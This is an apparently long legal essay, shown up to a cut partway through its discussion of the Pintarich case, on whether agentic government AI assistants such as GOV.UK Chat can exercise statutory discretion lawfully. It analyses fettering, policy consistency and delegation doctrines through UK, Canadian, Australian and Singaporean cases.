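# Can Agentic Government Assistants Exercise Discretion Lawfully? Fettering, Legitimate Expectation and Reasons in UK and Commonwealth Law

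## What do government assistants do, and what is discretion in law?

Government assistants are software that public bodies use to deal with the public. Some answer questions about tax or benefits, while others help people complete applications, sort the applications received, or prepare or take decisions. The newer ones run on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. The best known in the United Kingdom is GOV.UK Chat, launched in May 2026 by the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website.

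Many of the powers that the law gives public bodies leave a choice to the official who uses them. Courts in the UK and the Commonwealth have spent more than a century working out how officials must make these choices, nearly always on the assumption that the official is a person.

### Duties, discretions and policies

Suppose an Act of Parliament provides that a council "may" make a payment to a resident in hardship. (The example is invented, but British councils run similar schemes.) The word "may" gives the council a discretion, which is a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes after considering the individual case. The council can pay the full amount requested, pay part of it, or refuse. If the Act instead provided that the council "must" pay £200 to every resident who receives a certain benefit, the council would have a duty. An official would check whether the resident receives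 the benefit and would have no other decision to make. Statutes often mix the two. A council that "must" pay anyone it considers to be in hardship has no choice about paying, but it still has to judge who is in hardship.

A council that receives thousands of applications a year cannot sensibly decide each one from scratch, so it writes a policy on how it will normally use its discretion. For example, the policy might rule out payments to anyone with savings above £1,000. This helps officers in different offices treat similar people alike and gives residents a rough idea of whether they are likely to qualify.

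A council can depart from its own policy but not from legislation. If the £1,000 limit were in the Act, the council would have no power to pay a resident with £1,400 in the bank, however bad her circumstances. The limit is only in the council's policy, so if she explains that the £1,400 is for her mother's funeral next week, the officer can make an exception, and the law requires the officer at least to consider one. A savings limit can be worded the same way in an Act or a policy, so anyone who loads such rules into software has to know which came from Parliament and which the council wrote for itself.

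### What a court looks at

If the council refuses, the resident can ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. *AI and Public Law* (Lord Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice to government lawyers, sets out the usual grounds. The court considers whether the procedure was fair, whether the decision was within the legal limits of the power, whether it was within the range of reasonable responses and, in some cases, whether it was proportionate. Under these grounds, decision-makers must take account of the relevant considerations and no others, and must act for proper purposes. They must not fetter their discretion, which means limiting it unlawfully, typically by applying a policy without being open to exceptions. They also must not delegate it by passing the decision to someone, or something,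 other than the holder of the power.

So a judge hearing the funeral case would ask whether the officer considered what the resident said about the funeral or stopped reading at the figure of £1,400. The judge would not decide whether she deserves the money. If the officer stopped at the figure, the court would normally set the refusal aside and leave the council to retake the decision. The council might then lawfully refuse her again after considering her case properly.

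Three demands of this body of law bear most directly on government assistants:

- Whoever holds a discretion must stay open to the individual case, even where a policy points to an answer.
- A public body that has created an expectation by a promise or a settled practice may have to honour it, or at least hear from the people affected before going back on it.
- A public body must give reasons for a decision where a statute or fairness requires them, although, as Sales notes, it has no general duty to do so.

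Canada, Australia, New Zealand and other Commonwealth countries took judicial review from English law. They have since diverged on some points, most sharply on how far a promise can bind a public body to a particular outcome.

### Models, agents and system prompts

Automated decision-making is the use of software to take, recommend or prepare an administrative decision. It is older than language models and covers much more than them. Sales includes anything from a computerised decision tree, which leads an official through a decision in stages, to AI whose outputs even its programmers cannot predict.

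A decision tree built on the council's policy would only compare the resident's savings with £1,000. It has no input for the funeral. A language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text should come next, and it uses that ability to write a reply to whatever text it is given. It can process the resident's whole letter and write something relevant about the funeral. Only testing can show whether it would then treat the funeral as a reason to depart from the policy.

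An agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task over several steps and can use tools or act in other systems. According to Government Transformation's *Agentic AI trial to support citizens with life admin*, an agent can fill in an application form or book an appointment, whereas a chatbot would only describe how.

The organisation that deploys a model gives it standing instructions, known as the system prompt, which the model receives along with whatever the user types. Users do not normally see these instructions. GDS explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that its system prompt tells the model to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance. A council that wanted an agent to follow its hardship policy would probably put the policy in the system prompt too, or in documents for the agent to look up. Many councils would summarise such a policy for the public as "Applicants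 with savings above £1,000 are not eligible", but as an instruction to a model, that wording leaves out the officer's freedom to depart from the policy.

### Four things an assistant may do

The hardship payment also helps to separate the jobs that a public body might hand to an agent.

The assistant might answer questions about what the payment is, who can usually get it and where to apply. Answering them uses no legal power, because describing a scheme changes nobody's entitlement. The answers can still have legal consequences, because a public body's statements can create expectations that courts sometimes protect. In practice, a resident who reads that she is not eligible may also never apply, so no officer will consider her case.

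Guiding a person through a procedure goes further. The agent asks about her circumstances, picks the right form, helps her fill it in and tells her what evidence to attach. The council still makes the decision, but the agent now influences what the council knows when it does. If the agent asks about her savings but not what they are for, the council may not learn about the funeral.

Triage, or sorting cases, happens between the application and the decision. The agent might mark some applications as urgent, some as routine and some as suspect. An official still formally decides every case, but the label can affect how long the official spends on it and in what frame of mind. Triage can therefore influence how the legal power is used, even though it does not exercise that power. The British government already sorts cases with older kinds of software. Sales gives the examples of a Home Office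 tool that assigned risk ratings to visa applications, which significantly affected their outcome, and an opaque algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to choose which universal credit claims to investigate. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaigning charity, announced in 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the visa tool. Canadian and Australian agencies also have sorting tools.

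Finally, the agent might take the decision itself or draft it for an official to approve. Taking the decision means exercising the power, which raises the question of whether the law allows anyone but the official to do so. Drafting is harder to classify. An official who reads the file and sometimes rewrites drafts they disagree with is plainly still deciding, but one who approves two hundred drafts in an afternoon may be deciding only formally.

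It is hard to say how much of this goes on in the UK. Public Law Project, a legal charity that keeps a register called Tracking Automated Government, had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making as of 2025. That figure is best read as a minimum, since an outside body can list only the tools it finds, and it is not a count of language models. The number has probably grown. Sales cites a 2024 survey by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, which found that few government bodies had AI in wide use but that 70% were piloting it and planning to use it.

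### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat does the first of the four jobs. The fullest official description is *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 7 October 2025. The tool was then in a four-week test with at most 2,000 users.

The record describes a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant documents and a model then writes an answer from them. GDS removes GOV.UK pages that are likely to hold personal data or are otherwise unsuitable, which leaves about 100,000. It splits these into roughly 700,000 passages and stores each in a numerical form that can be searched by meaning. The system first checks each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects it if it finds any. A language model then classifies the question by the kind of response it needs. The system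 retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the question, and the model drafts an answer. A language model screens the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. The user then sees the answer with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them. In October 2025 the model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which GDS used without further training, though the model may well have changed since.

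In its transparency record, DSIT states that the tool neither makes decisions nor assists with them, so it offers users no route of appeal, only the linked guidance. GDS's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), adds that Chat "does not attempt to provide advice". Avoiding advice is not easy, however, when DSIT also promises, in the same record, responses tailored to the user's question and guidance suited to their circumstances. One of the real questions that GDS quotes in *GOV.UK app* (2026) is whether there is financial help for someone who is unable to work, and a person who asks that wants to know what to do next.

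GOV.UK Chat has grown quickly. In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). GDS then switched it on for users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 but did not announce it until 14 May. Between those dates, GDS recorded more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions, with tax, driving and benefits the most popular subjects. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users at that point, that Chat is opt-in, and that GDS puts its accuracy in tests at 90%. The government promised in its press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, that helplines would stay open. In August, GDS still described Chat as experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

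GDS wants Chat to do more than answer questions. Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations* quotes GDS's idea that Chat could move "from providing answers to performing actions", and in July 2026 GDS wrote that it was exploring how agentic AI could help users complete tasks.

### The employment assistant

The UK government's most direct attempt at such an agent is a separate project. It announced in August 2025, in *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, that it would test agents on employment and skills first. If that worked, agents might later help people who move house to update a driving licence or register with a new GP, with a possible national rollout from late 2027. According to AI News' *Anthropic selected to build government AI assistant pilot* (2026), DSIT chose Anthropic, which makes Claude, on 27 January 2026 to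 help build and pilot the employment assistant.

Anthropic describes an agentic system that will guide people through government processes as well as answer their questions. It is meant to give jobseekers personalised career advice, help them find training, explain what support exists, and route them to services according to their circumstances. It also remembers earlier conversations, though users control what it keeps and can opt out. Futurescot reported that using it would be optional. The assistant's purpose is to give advice, which GOV.UK Chat has a filter to remove. Most of what Anthropic lists is guiding, the second of the four jobs. The routing could become triage if the assistant decides which service a person gets rather than just suggesting one.

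The pilot moved faster than first expected. In January Futurescot reported that it would begin later in the year, but on 16 March Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told Parliament that GDS was already running it and that it would conclude soon. He was answering a question about user satisfaction, call centre volumes and accuracy, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). He gave no figures for any of them and said that an evaluation would follow. The pilot has most likely ended, but GDS does not appear to have published the evaluation, and nothing official suggests that the assistant has gone into general use.

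In June 2026 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, announced a three-month DWP trial of an AI assistant for career development and job applications (The Star, *Starmer to roll out UK job centre tools*, 2026). It is unclear whether this trial is connected to the Anthropic pilot. DWP also planned to open a combined digital *Jobs and careers service* in England in October.

The newest project comes closest to exercising a legal power. From January 2027, government engineers will work inside the Liverpool City Region's combined authority and its six councils on tools for 16- to 24-year-olds who are out of work and education, or at risk of it. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026), AI could help to identify which young people might need support, while trained professionals will "always make the decisions" about what support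 they get. That promise does not cover the initial triage, so a young person whom the software fails to pick out may never come before a professional.

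## When is a policy applied too rigidly to be lawful?

A council officer who stops reading at the figure of £1,400 and refuses the application has fettered the council's discretion, and few lawyers would defend the refusal. The cases that reach the courts are usually harder, because officials have read what the applicant sent before refusing under a policy against paying. In the two English cases that lawyers still cite first, the public body did much the same and won.

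### A wharf and 200,000 gas cylinders

In *R v Port of London Authority, ex parte Kynoch* (1919), a company that owned land beside the Thames applied to the Port of London Authority for permission to build a deep-water wharf there. The Authority refused because Parliament had given it the duty of providing such facilities itself. The Court of Appeal let the refusal stand because the Authority had first considered the application fully on its merits.

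Lord Justice Bankes said that a public body may adopt a policy for legitimate reasons, tell an applicant what it is, hear him, and then turn him down unless his case is exceptional. The body acts unlawfully, he said, if it decides "not to hear any application of a particular character by whomsoever made".

Fifty years later, in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords had to apply this to a fixed cost threshold. The Industrial Development Act 1966 provided that the Board of Trade "may" pay a business a grant towards new plant, normally 20% of the cost. The Board's policy was to pay nothing on any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen sold gas in returnable metal cylinders that cost about £20 each. It spent more than £4 million on them in the three years after the Act came into force, so a grant at the normal rate would have been about £800,000. British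 Oxygen asked the courts to declare that the Board could not refuse a grant solely because each cylinder cost less than £25.

The company lost on this point. Lord Reid, who gave the main speech, found that the Act gave the Board a discretion without guidance on how to use it, and gave nobody a right to a grant. The Minister, who had by then taken over from the Board, could not act in bad faith, or so unreasonably that he was not really exercising the discretion. Apart from these limits, Lord Reid found nothing to stop the Minister adopting a limiting rule if he thought good administration required one.

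Lord Reid thought it mattered little whether the £25 limit was called a policy or a rule. A large department that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have developed a policy precise enough to be called a rule. He had no objection to that, provided the department was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The officials had carefully considered everything British Oxygen put to them, and he had no doubt that they would continue to do so.

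British Oxygen's best argument was that it was spending millions on cylinders, even though each one fell £5 short of the limit. Viscount Dilhorne replied that Parliament cannot have intended a firm that bought an article in bulk to be able to get a grant when a firm that bought only a few could not. He also doubted the Bankes test itself. It seemed to him "somewhat pointless and a waste of time" for officials to consider applications that their policy was bound to defeat, although people could always argue for a change of policy. None of the other judges joined him in that doubt, and officials still have a duty to listen.

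### What a court looks for

To show fettering, a claimant needs to establish that the body had a discretion, had a policy on how to use it, and refused to listen to a case for departing from that policy.

A claimant can argue fettering only if the public body had a discretion, so they cannot use this ground to challenge a harsh result that the Act itself dictates. The parties seldom dispute that a policy exists, because the body usually relies on it. Most of the argument is about whether the body considered the person's case for an exception.

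Officials can meet the duty to listen by reading a letter, since Lord Reid was clear that the applicant need not get an oral hearing. They need not agree with the letter, but they must be open to it. In *Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government v West Berkshire* (2016), the Court of Appeal described the duty as bringing one's mind to bear on every case. A decision-maker cannot blindly follow an existing policy without considering people's arguments that their case is an exception.

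A policy with an exception that hardly ever applies may still be too rigid to be lawful. In April 2006 it emerged that 1,013 foreign prisoners had left prison before anyone considered whether to deport them. The Home Office responded by detaining nearly all foreign prisoners when their sentences ended, even though its published policy still contained a presumption in favour of release. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, described the practice to the Prime Minister as a "near blanket ban" on release. Officials could make exceptions on compassionate grounds, and between December 2006 and July 2008 they released 15 people.

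Two of the detainees, Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty, took their cases to the UK Supreme Court, which decided *Walumba Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* in 2011. The High Court judge had thought that the practice fell short of a blanket policy, but Lord Dyson, in the leading judgment, held that it had been one from the start. Compassionate exceptions were rare. More importantly, the law treats being unable to deport someone within a reasonable time as a decisive ground for release, but officials released nobody on that ground for the first year and a half.

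The low number of releases cannot be the whole explanation, since the Board of Trade could lawfully have refused a grant on every £20 cylinder in the country. The two cases seem to differ in the power being exercised. A caseworker must consider the particular detainee's prospects of removal to stay within the legal limits on detention. The 1966 Act set no equivalent limits and left the Board free to exclude cheap items altogether. If that is right, how much individual attention the law requires depends partly on what the statute makes relevant, and the policy alone is not enough to determine it.

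### Must a policy list its exceptions?

In November 2014 the government announced in Parliament that councils should not seek affordable housing contributions from developments of ten homes or fewer with a total floor space of up to 1,000 square metres. The announcement allowed a lower threshold in some rural areas but had no general exception. Two councils objected that it amounted to an order to ignore their own local plans, which have statutory priority in planning decisions. The High Court agreed with them, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *West Berkshire*.

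Lord Justice Laws and Lord Justice Treacy said that whoever decides a case must be open to exceptions, but that whoever writes the policy may state it in unqualified terms. They thought it would be "idle, and most likely confusing" to make every policy carry a reminder of the rule against fettering. The law imposes that rule on the application of policies, so it need not appear in their text. Evidence of fettering therefore comes mainly from how officials treat requests for exceptions, and only secondarily from the policy's wording.

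Both principles apply whether or not the same body writes the policy and decides the cases. A council that simply obeys a minister's policy may also be acting under dictation, which is a separate fault. The policy must be rational and made in good faith, and the policy-writer cannot tell decision-makers to act against the statute.

The hardship council could therefore lawfully adopt a policy that reads "Applicants with savings above £1,000 are not eligible", as long as its officers really consider requests for exceptions. To decide whether they do, a court would have to look at what happened to those requests.

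### Powers that do not come from Parliament

The rule has a large gap because it does not cover government powers that come from the royal prerogative or the common law rather than an Act of Parliament, such as issuing passports, making treaties and helping British citizens in trouble abroad. The UK Supreme Court considered such a power in *R v The Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2014), usually known as *Sandiford*.

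Lindsay Sandiford was sentenced to death in Indonesia for drug offences. She asked the Foreign Office to pay for a lawyer for her appeal. Her initial request was for about £2,600 to cover the expenses of a local lawyer who would otherwise work for free. The Foreign Office had a published policy of not paying for lawyers, with no exceptions.

Lord Carnwath and Lord Mance explained why such a policy can be lawful. When Parliament confers a power rather than a duty, it must have contemplated that the holder might use the power differently in different circumstances. A holder who decides in advance to use it in only one way defeats that intention. Parliament does not confer prerogative powers, so there is no such intention to defeat, and the government may decide never to make an exception. The judges relied on an earlier case about a compensation scheme for British civilians whom the Japanese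 had interned during the Second World War. The government could fix rigid criteria for that scheme because it had set it up without a statute.

Courts can still review the use of a prerogative power on other grounds, including irrationality, and the judges called for "keen scrutiny" where a citizen's life was at stake. They also found that the gap did not decide Sandiford's case. Officials had considered the low cost and her lack of other funds, which she said made her case special. They concluded that they could not fairly distinguish between prisoners by the cost of their lawyers, that her family seemed able to raise the money, and that her finances were no worse than those of others facing execution. Considering her case in this way would probably have counted as listening under a statutory power too.

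This reasoning has critics, including Paul Daly, a scholar of administrative law. In *Fettering the Prerogative*, on his blog Administrative Law Matters, he recalls that he had already objected to a Court of Appeal decision that let the executive fetter the prerogative. A person refused under a rigid policy is no better off because the power comes from the prerogative rather than a statute. The difference between the two kinds of power matters little for most government assistants, because benefits, tax and immigration decisions and the powers of councils rest on statutes. It could matter for an agent that runs a grant or compensation scheme that ministers set up without legislation.

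### The duty to follow the policy

Public bodies can act unlawfully by being inconsistent as well as by being too rigid, and *Lumba* is again the main authority. The Home Office's published policy favoured release, while its caseworkers followed a secret one that favoured detention. Lord Dyson held that a decision-maker must follow the published policy unless there are good reasons not to. Anyone affected has a right to have their case considered under whatever lawful policy the body has adopted.

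The Home Office's breach of this duty made the two men's detention unlawful, but they received only nominal damages because it could have detained them under the published policy anyway, according to the UK Constitutional Law Association's *Lumba v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011). Three of the nine judges dissented.

The UK Supreme Court took the duty further in *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015). Mr Mandalia, an Indian accountancy student, applied to extend his visa. The immigration rules required him to show that he had held at least £5,400 for 28 consecutive days, but the bank statement he sent covered only 22. His balance never fell below £11,018 in that period, and the statement was numbered 64 and opened with a sum brought forward from the previous sheet. The UK Border Agency refused the application without asking him for evidence of the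 other six days.

The agency's internal "process instruction" set out 19 steps for caseworkers to follow when evidence was missing. They were to ask for bank statements missing from a series, and to give the applicant the benefit of the doubt if they were unsure whether the evidence existed. Mr Mandalia did not know about the instruction when he applied, and nobody mentioned it at his first appeal, where he had no lawyer. The Supreme Court still ruled in his favour, holding that the instruction obliged the agency to ask him for the missing statements before it refused his application.

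Two points in Lord Wilson's judgment apply well beyond visas. First, an applicant can rely on a policy he did not know about. Lord Wilson treated the duty to follow policy as separate from legitimate expectation, and based it on the need for public bodies to deal straightforwardly and consistently with people. Lawyers used to explain the duty as a kind of legitimate expectation, like the one a promise to an individual can create, but he departed from that explanation because Mr Mandalia could hardly have expected anything from a document he had never seen. Second, the court decides for itself what a policy means. The government had argued that a series has missing statements only if the applicant has sent both the first and the last. Lord Wilson called this narrow reading pedantry, and it did not matter whether the agency could reasonably have adopted it.

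Public bodies do not always have a legal duty to act consistently. In *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), the competition regulator had settled with several companies in a tobacco pricing investigation. It mistakenly gave one of them an assurance about later appeals and eventually refunded that company's penalty. Others that had settled sought the same treatment, but the Supreme Court rejected their claim. According to Sales, the court's position was that equal treatment is generally desirable but is not a free-standing principle of administrative law. People can hold a public body to its policy, but they cannot usually require it to repeat a mistake it made in someone else's favour.

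### Following a policy while staying open to departure

A council must follow its policy unless it has a good reason to depart from it, and it must consider whether it has such a reason before applying the policy. These duties cover different mistakes, so a council can meet both in practice without much trouble.

Suppose a resident with £900 in savings applies for the hardship payment. Her savings are under the limit, but the officer refuses because he thinks she spends too much on her phone. If the policy does not mention spending habits, he has departed from it to her disadvantage and would need a good reason. Sales adds that fairness may require a body to hear from someone before it departs from a policy that favours them. The policy is against the resident with £1,400 and a funeral to pay for, so the officer has to consider whether the funeral is a good reason to depart from it. He may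 decide it is not, perhaps because a separate fund pays for funerals.

In both cases the decision-maker starts from the policy, reads the file, and departs from the policy if something in the file justifies it. Lord Dyson approved this approach in *Lumba*, even for decisions to detain people. He held that the Home Office may have a "normal practice" of detaining certain people, provided that it stays within the legal limits on detention and considers each case individually. In *Mandalia*, Lord Wilson also checked the process instruction against the rule on fettering and found that it left caseworkers ample flexibility.

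The duty to apply a policy consistently can conflict with the duty to consider individual cases on their merits, at least in marginal cases. An officer who makes an exception for one funeral will soon receive similar requests, and a run of similar exceptions starts to look like a new policy. In Sandiford's case, the Foreign Office believed that paying for her lawyer would in effect change its policy, because several other prisoners were in a similar position. The Supreme Court accepted that an exception would have set a precedent. A body may take that into account when it decides whether to depart from its policy, but it may not refuse to consider the request for that reason. Sales quotes an older judgment that an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases".

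### Canada, Australia and Singapore

Courts elsewhere in the Commonwealth apply a similar rule, though the results can differ. In Canada, *Stemijon Investments Ltd v Canada* (2011) concerned companies that had filed tax forms late and asked the revenue authority to waive the penalties. The official refused after considering only the situations listed in a departmental circular, although the Act contained no such list. The Federal Court of Appeal held that the official had fettered his discretion, and that a fettered decision is automatically unreasonable. But it left the refusal in place because the companies' excuses were so weak that a new decision would have had the same result.

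The applicant in *Kanthasamy v Canada* (2015) had come from Sri Lanka as a teenager and asked to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds. Official guidelines described the test as "unusual and undeserved or disproportionate hardship", and the immigration officer treated those words as a threshold and refused the application. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada thought this was wrong. The guidelines could help an officer apply the statute, but the statutory test was broader than their wording, and the officer should have weighed all the relevant humanitarian considerations. The court set the refusal aside.

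The Australian case closest to the work of a benefits assistant is *Green v Daniels* (1977). Karen Green left school in Tasmania at 16 and claimed unemployment benefit. The department's policy was not to pay school leavers until the summer holidays were over. Under the Act, however, eligibility depended on whether she was unemployed, was willing and able to work, and had taken reasonable steps to find a job. Justice Stephen of the High Court of Australia held that the department could not substitute a date for those criteria. He did not award her the benefit himself, but left the department to decide her claim under the criteria in the Act. A date rule is very easy to program, and software that applied this one perfectly would have made the same legal error in every case.

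Australia also has a tribunal system that retakes many decisions on their merits. In *Re Drake (No 2)* (1979), a deportation case, Justice Brennan decided that the tribunal should apply a minister's lawful policy unless there were cogent reasons not to, such as injustice in the particular case. Lord Dyson later required something similar of decision-makers in *Lumba*.

Singapore's leading case, *Lines International v Singapore Tourist Promotion Board* (1997), arose from restrictions on gambling cruises. The High Court accepted that a public body may adopt a general policy if the policy is not unreasonable, the people affected can find out what it is, and the body is prepared to hear individual cases. The English courts did not require that people be able to find out the policy until 2011, and they reached that requirement through different reasoning.

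In any of these countries, the resident whose letter about the funeral went unread would probably establish that the council had acted unlawfully, but her remedy is less certain. A Canadian court might follow *Stemijon* and let the refusal stand if it thought she was bound to be refused again. An English claimant can also win on the law and gain very little, as the nominal damages in *Lumba* show.

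### Is a system prompt a policy?

No court appears to have decided whether an agent's system prompt is a policy in this sense, so the answer has to be inferred from cases about human caseworkers. The closest is *Mandalia*, where the process instruction was an internal document that told caseworkers, step by step, how to process applications. The applicant did not know its terms, but the Supreme Court treated it as policy and held the agency to it. If a council gives an agent a prompt that sets out how to assess hardship applications, it is hard to see why a court would treat the prompt differently just because software follows it.

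That reasoning covers only the parts of a prompt that affect how the body uses a legal power. An instruction to write in short sentences, for example, does not affect how the body decides hardship payments. GOV.UK Chat's instruction to rely only on GOV.UK guidance probably falls outside the rule as well, because Chat makes no decisions. The argument for applying the rule is much stronger when an agent drafts decisions or recommends whom to refuse.

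If a prompt is a policy, under *West Berkshire* the council could write it in absolute terms. But the Court of Appeal assumed a reader who knows that the law adds an exception to every policy, or who can ask a lawyer. A model may not infer that exception. Sales worries that automated systems apply rigid criteria uniformly, and suggests that courts may find them unsuitable where exceptions are likely to be needed. His description fits a decision tree better than a language model. Since fettering is proved by how a decision-maker treats exceptions, a court would probably be more interested in how the agent handled requests for them than in how the council worded the prompt.

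In *Lumba*, the government's lawyer accepted that an unpublished policy must not be inconsistent with a published one. A council could break this rule by accident. Its published policy might run to twelve pages and include a paragraph on funerals. If someone cut it to half a page for the prompt and dropped that paragraph, the agent would be working from an unpublished policy that was stricter than the published one, much as the Home Office's caseworkers were. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), Sales similarly warns that governments may oversimplify a policy problem to make it easier to automate.

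Lord Dyson also held that a body should publish a policy if it will inform discretionary decisions on which the affected person has a right to make representations. The body must publish what that person needs to know to make "informed and meaningful representations" before the decision. It need not publish drafts or details that do not affect the substance of decisions, and there may be compelling reasons, such as national security, to keep some policies secret. A council using an agent would probably have to publish the criteria in the prompt, but not necessarily the prompt itself. If the council told its agent to treat large cash deposits as a sign of undeclared income, a resident would need to know that to explain that the £500 in her account came from relatives for the funeral. The council might answer that publication would help people to cheat. *Lumba* allows for that argument but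 does not settle how far it extends.

The date of a prompt could matter too. The process instruction in *Mandalia* applied to applications made before 6 September 2012, when the agency withdrew it, and the court judged the refusal by the version in force when Mr Mandalia applied. Developers may change a prompt several times a month, so a council that keeps no record of old versions could be unable to show a court which policy it had applied.

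It is less clear what a court would do about behaviour that nobody wrote down, such as an agent refusing nearly every request for an exception even though its prompt tells it to consider them. A policy can exist without a written text. In *Lumba*, caseworkers had no formal written guidance on the secret policy until November 2007, but Lord Dyson still held that there had been a blanket policy since April 2006. Ministers had chosen that policy, however, whereas a council might not know that its agent behaves this way, and a court might then hesitate to call the behaviour a policy. Applicants could still challenge individual refusals if neither a person nor the agent had considered what they had to say.

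## Can software take a decision that the law gives to an official?

If an agent read the resident's letter about her mother's funeral and made a sensible exception, it would not have applied the policy too rigidly, but the payment could still be unlawful. Parliament gave the decision to the council, and nobody at the council would have made it. Whoever holds a discretion must normally exercise it themselves, and this rule matters most for agents that take or draft decisions.

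### The rule against delegation

The Court of Appeal applied the rule strictly in *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953). A national board had the power to discipline dockers and could delegate it to local boards. The London board delegated it to its port manager, who suspended a group of dockers during a dispute about unloading sugar. The court held that the suspensions had no legal effect, because nothing in the scheme allowed the London board to delegate the power. The dockers did not have to show that the port manager was incompetent or had treated them unfairly.

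Parliament often allows some delegation. In England and Wales, the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council act through a committee, a sub-committee, one of its officers or another council, so an officer can decide hardship payments that a statute entrusts to "the council". The list does not include software, and a court would have to read "officer" very broadly to include a software agent.

Ministers have more freedom because of *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Wartime regulations let the Commissioners of Works requisition property, and a senior civil servant used this power to take over a company's factory. The Court of Appeal rejected the company's argument that the minister should have considered the matter in person. Lord Greene explained that ministers have too many functions to attend to them all, and that if they had to, "public business could not be carried on" (quoted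 in FTB Chambers' *Government Powers*, 2020). He added that an official's decision is, constitutionally, the minister's own. On this view, the official acts as the minister, so there is no delegation. The minister must answer to Parliament for the decision, and for the choice of official if an important matter went to someone too junior to handle it.

In the House of Lords case *Regina v Secretary of State for the Home Department ex parte Oladehinde* (1990), Lord Griffiths described the doctrine as covering members of the department for whom the minister "accepts responsibility", and noted that Parliament can still require a minister to decide in person. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court found that Parliament had done so for internment in Northern Ireland. A junior minister had made the order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, although only the Secretary of State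 could lawfully do so. The court therefore quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

Molot's *The Carltona Doctrine and the Recent Amendments to the Interpretation Act* describes the qualifications Canadian courts added when they adopted the doctrine. Canada's Interpretation Act now lets "a person appointed to serve" in a minister's department act for the minister, if that person's position is appropriate to the task.

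### Does Carltona extend to software?

No British court appears to have decided whether software can act as the minister, as an official can. Sales told government lawyers in 2025 that they cannot assume it can. He added that a statutory permission to delegate to a person may not cover an automated system either. Lord Greene gave several reasons why an official can act as the minister, and some apply to software better than others.

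The argument from workload applies easily to software, since a department that receives millions of claims needs help at least as much as the Commissioners of Works did. But the argument establishes only that ministers need help, which civil servants already provide.

Ministers' responsibility to Parliament could also extend to software, since they have often had to answer for failed computer systems. But a minister may find it harder to explain a single refusal by software. If an official refuses a claim, the minister can find out why and, if necessary, have the official retrained or moved, whereas a department may be unable to find out why a complex model produced a particular answer. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, suggested that courts may then have to presume that the decision was unlawful and require a human official to retake it.

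Competence seems the least serious obstacle. Lord Greene expected ministers to choose officials senior enough to do the work competently. Software has no seniority, but a department can test it on thousands of past cases, which is more testing than most new recruits get.

The strongest objection to applying *Carltona* to software is that Parliament did not intend it. Courts read a statute that names the minister as including civil servants because everyone knows that departments act through them. Sales points out that legislators have seldom thought about automation, even when passing modern Acts. This is not conclusive, since courts do interpret old Acts in the light of new technology. However, in 1998 Parliament passed a section allowing computers to decide benefit claims. It would hardly have needed to if *Carltona* already covered them, although the government could argue that the section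 merely removed a doubt.

If a department calls software a tool, like a calculator, and treats its decisions as those of the official who set it up, the argument works well for a duty but badly for a discretion. An official who programs a computer to pay £200 to everyone on a certain benefit has already made the whole decision. With a discretion, the official would have settled every case before anyone applied, which the rule against fettering forbids. With a language model, it is also hard to say that the official settled anything, since nobody can be sure in advance what the model will write. *Carltona* therefore probably does not let software exercise a discretion on its own.

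### The letter in Pintarich

If software sends a decision letter and no official has considered the case, the letter may not count as a decision. The main authority is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case about technology much simpler than an agent.

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed A$1,156,787.72, about $821,000 in tax and about $335,000 in interest. The tax office had a discretion to cancel interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel all the interest he owed. The request went to Ian Celantano, a tax officer, who discussed it with Mr Pintarich by phone. According to Mr Celantano's note, Mr Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Mr Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February "it will all be over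 and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank.

Mr Celantano typed some details into one of the office's hundreds of templates, and the system produced and sent a letter that he never read. The letter read, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43". It described this as a "payout figure" that included interest, though the sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax alone. Mr Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest got there. The bank relied on the letter when it lent Mr Pintarich the money, and he paid on the due date. In May 2015 the tax office refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded another $344,604.90. A year later it agreed to cancel part of that sum.

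Mr Pintarich argued that the letter had already cancelled the interest, so the tax office had no power to decide the matter again. He lost by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they held that an official makes a decision only when he reaches a conclusion in his own mind and then expresses it. Mr Celantano had reached a conclusion about giving Mr Pintarich time to pay, but none about the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel more than $75,000.

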